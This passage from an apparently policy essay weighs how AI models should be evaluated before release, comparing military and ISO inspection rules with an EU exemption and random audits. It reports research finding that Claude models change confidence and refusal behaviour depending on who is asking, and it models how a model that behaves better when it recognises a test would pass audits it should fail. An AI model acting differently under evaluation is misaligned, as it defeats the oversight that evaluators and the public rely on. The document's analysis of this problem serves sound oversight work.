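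Models also respond to who appears to be asking. In *User awareness in frontier models* (Transluce, August 2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the details of 280 users, split equally among famous AI figures, unknown people at the same organisations, other celebrities and ordinary Americans. With the AI figures, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving hard problems. It refused their borderline requests about as often as those from ordinary users.

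Some individual differences were much larger. Claude was suspicious of borderline requests 7.3 points less often when they came from Amanda Askell, who leads its character training, and 14 points more often when they came from the linguist Emily Bender. Claude rarely explained why in its written reasoning. In the main experiment, it mentioned a possible test in 1.5% of trials and the user's identity in 0.84%.

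Zhong and colleagues did not test dangerous capabilities, and they found nothing obviously harmful in the narrow range of situations they tried. The small average shifts are reassuring for routine measurements, but outside experts could easily miss a shift of this size in a failure rate. They would need about 7,600 tests under each identity for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 10% rate and an 11.4% rate.

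Larger shifts would undermine both tiers. If a model fails 10% of the time in ordinary use but only 5% of the time when it recognises a test, its chance of passing the 61-test plan rises from 5% to 41%. If models could recognise both the automated screen and the experts' tests, the two tiers would also tend to miss the same models.

This strengthens the case for sampling ordinary use as well. Anthropic similarly advises that the real-world risk implied by a failure found in an audit depends partly on whether the model would behave the same way elsewhere.

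### Less inspection after a good record

Factories have long inspected reliable suppliers less often. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) sets out *switching rules*, which change the amount of inspection according to recent results:

| Change | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Inspectors reject two of five or fewer consecutive batches |
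| Tightened to normal | Inspectors accept five batches in a row |
| Normal to reduced | Inspectors accept ten batches in a row with few enough defects, and production is steady |
| Reduced to normal | Inspectors reject a batch, or production becomes irregular |
| Tightened to suspended | Rejections under tightened inspection reach five |

After a suspension, inspection resumes only once the supplier has corrected the problem. Resubmitted batches don't count towards the record, so a supplier can't improve its record by presenting the same batch again. According to ISO (2005), the international standards body, switching rules protect consumers when quality falls and reward consistently good quality with cheaper inspection.

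*Skip-lot* rules go further and let some batches through without inspection. Harold Dodge, who had helped develop acceptance sampling, introduced them in 1955. Under ISO's skip-lot standard (2005), inspectors skip batches at random with a set probability, so even a trusted supplier never knows which ones they will check.

Ten acceptances in a row are much stronger evidence than one. A model with a 5% failure rate has a 41% chance of passing the 61-test plan, but ten such models have only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of all passing. Ten models with a 1% failure rate would all pass 79% of the time. The prospect of losing this record also adds to the developer's penalty for a violation.

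The main drawback of skipping inspections is that inspectors discover a decline in quality later. *Skip-Lot Sampling* (1990) therefore assesses sampling plans partly by how quickly they reveal a sudden change. Suppose an evaluator tests one version in four and a developer's failure rate jumps to 10%. On average, about three bad versions would reach the public before the evaluator rejected one. If it tested every version, the average would be about 0.05.

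### Does one model's record predict the next?

Switching rules depend on a supplier making successive batches in essentially the same way. AI developers often change a model's size, training data and tools between versions to change what it can do. A developer that releases four versions a year would also need two and a half years to collect ten acceptances, and by then the results from its early models might be weak evidence about the latest one.

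Zhong and colleagues provide some evidence on how far behaviour carries over between models. They tested 24 models from six families with Askell's identity and with ordinary ones. Her identity lowered confidence in 22 of the 24, so the direction was fairly predictable. The size of the effect did not rise or fall steadily with release date, and Claude Opus 4.7 showed a larger shift in grading than Opus 4.8. In a full run on GLM-5.2, another company's model, a different person's identity had the largest overall effect and Askell's ranked 45th. An evaluator could therefore use an earlier model's record to decide what to look for, but not to predict how large the problem would be. This evidence covers one mild behaviour, and dangerous capabilities may follow a different pattern.

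Even if some developers are consistently safer than others, a short record may not justify skipping evaluations. Suppose half of all developers have 1% of their releases over-threshold and the other half have 9%, for an average of 5%. After experts who make no mistakes have found ten of a developer's releases harmless, the chance that its next release is over-threshold falls only to 3.4%. That is still above the 1.1% at which an evaluation was worth doing in the earlier example.

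The EU exemption for "similarly safe" models suits changing products better than the industrial rules do in one respect, because the developer has to compare the new model itself with a reference model instead of relying on past results. It is weaker in other ways. A model can serve as the reference because it was on the market before the code was published, even if no outsider ever examined it. If a reference model later proves unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped, whereas a single rejected batch ends reduced inspection under the military standard.

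The exemption also includes no random audits. If 160 of the 200 releases qualified, auditing a random 11% of them would take about 18 evaluations a year. These audits would give developers a reason to apply the exemption honestly and would show how often dangerous models qualify for it.

### Why developers want predictable rules

Developers have good reasons to dislike unpredictable audits. An 11% chance of a 20-business-day audit adds only about two business days to the average release, but any one model is delayed either four weeks or not at all. A company that has booked computing capacity and promised customers a release date can't plan around the average.

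Clear rules also protect developers from arbitrary treatment, since an evaluator with complete discretion could examine one company's models more harshly than a rival's. Cook (2022) argues in *Military Standard 105* that manufacturers need objective standards too, and that the economic benefits of standardisation outweigh the statistical gains from designing a sampling plan for each case. The military standard adapts to experience under explicit rules. The experts who led the drafting of the European code's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, to make changes more predictable for developers.

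Private testing also has legitimate uses. Singh and colleagues accept that developers may want feedback on unfinished models and that choosing between several final candidates is a normal part of development.

Most of this predictability is compatible with random audits. A regulator can publish the audit rate, the maximum length of an audit, the definition of a failure, the number of failures allowed and the penalties, while keeping the choice of models and test cases secret. It could also let a developer release a low-risk model during an audit, provided that the developer could withdraw it if the experts found a problem. This condition excludes open-weight models.
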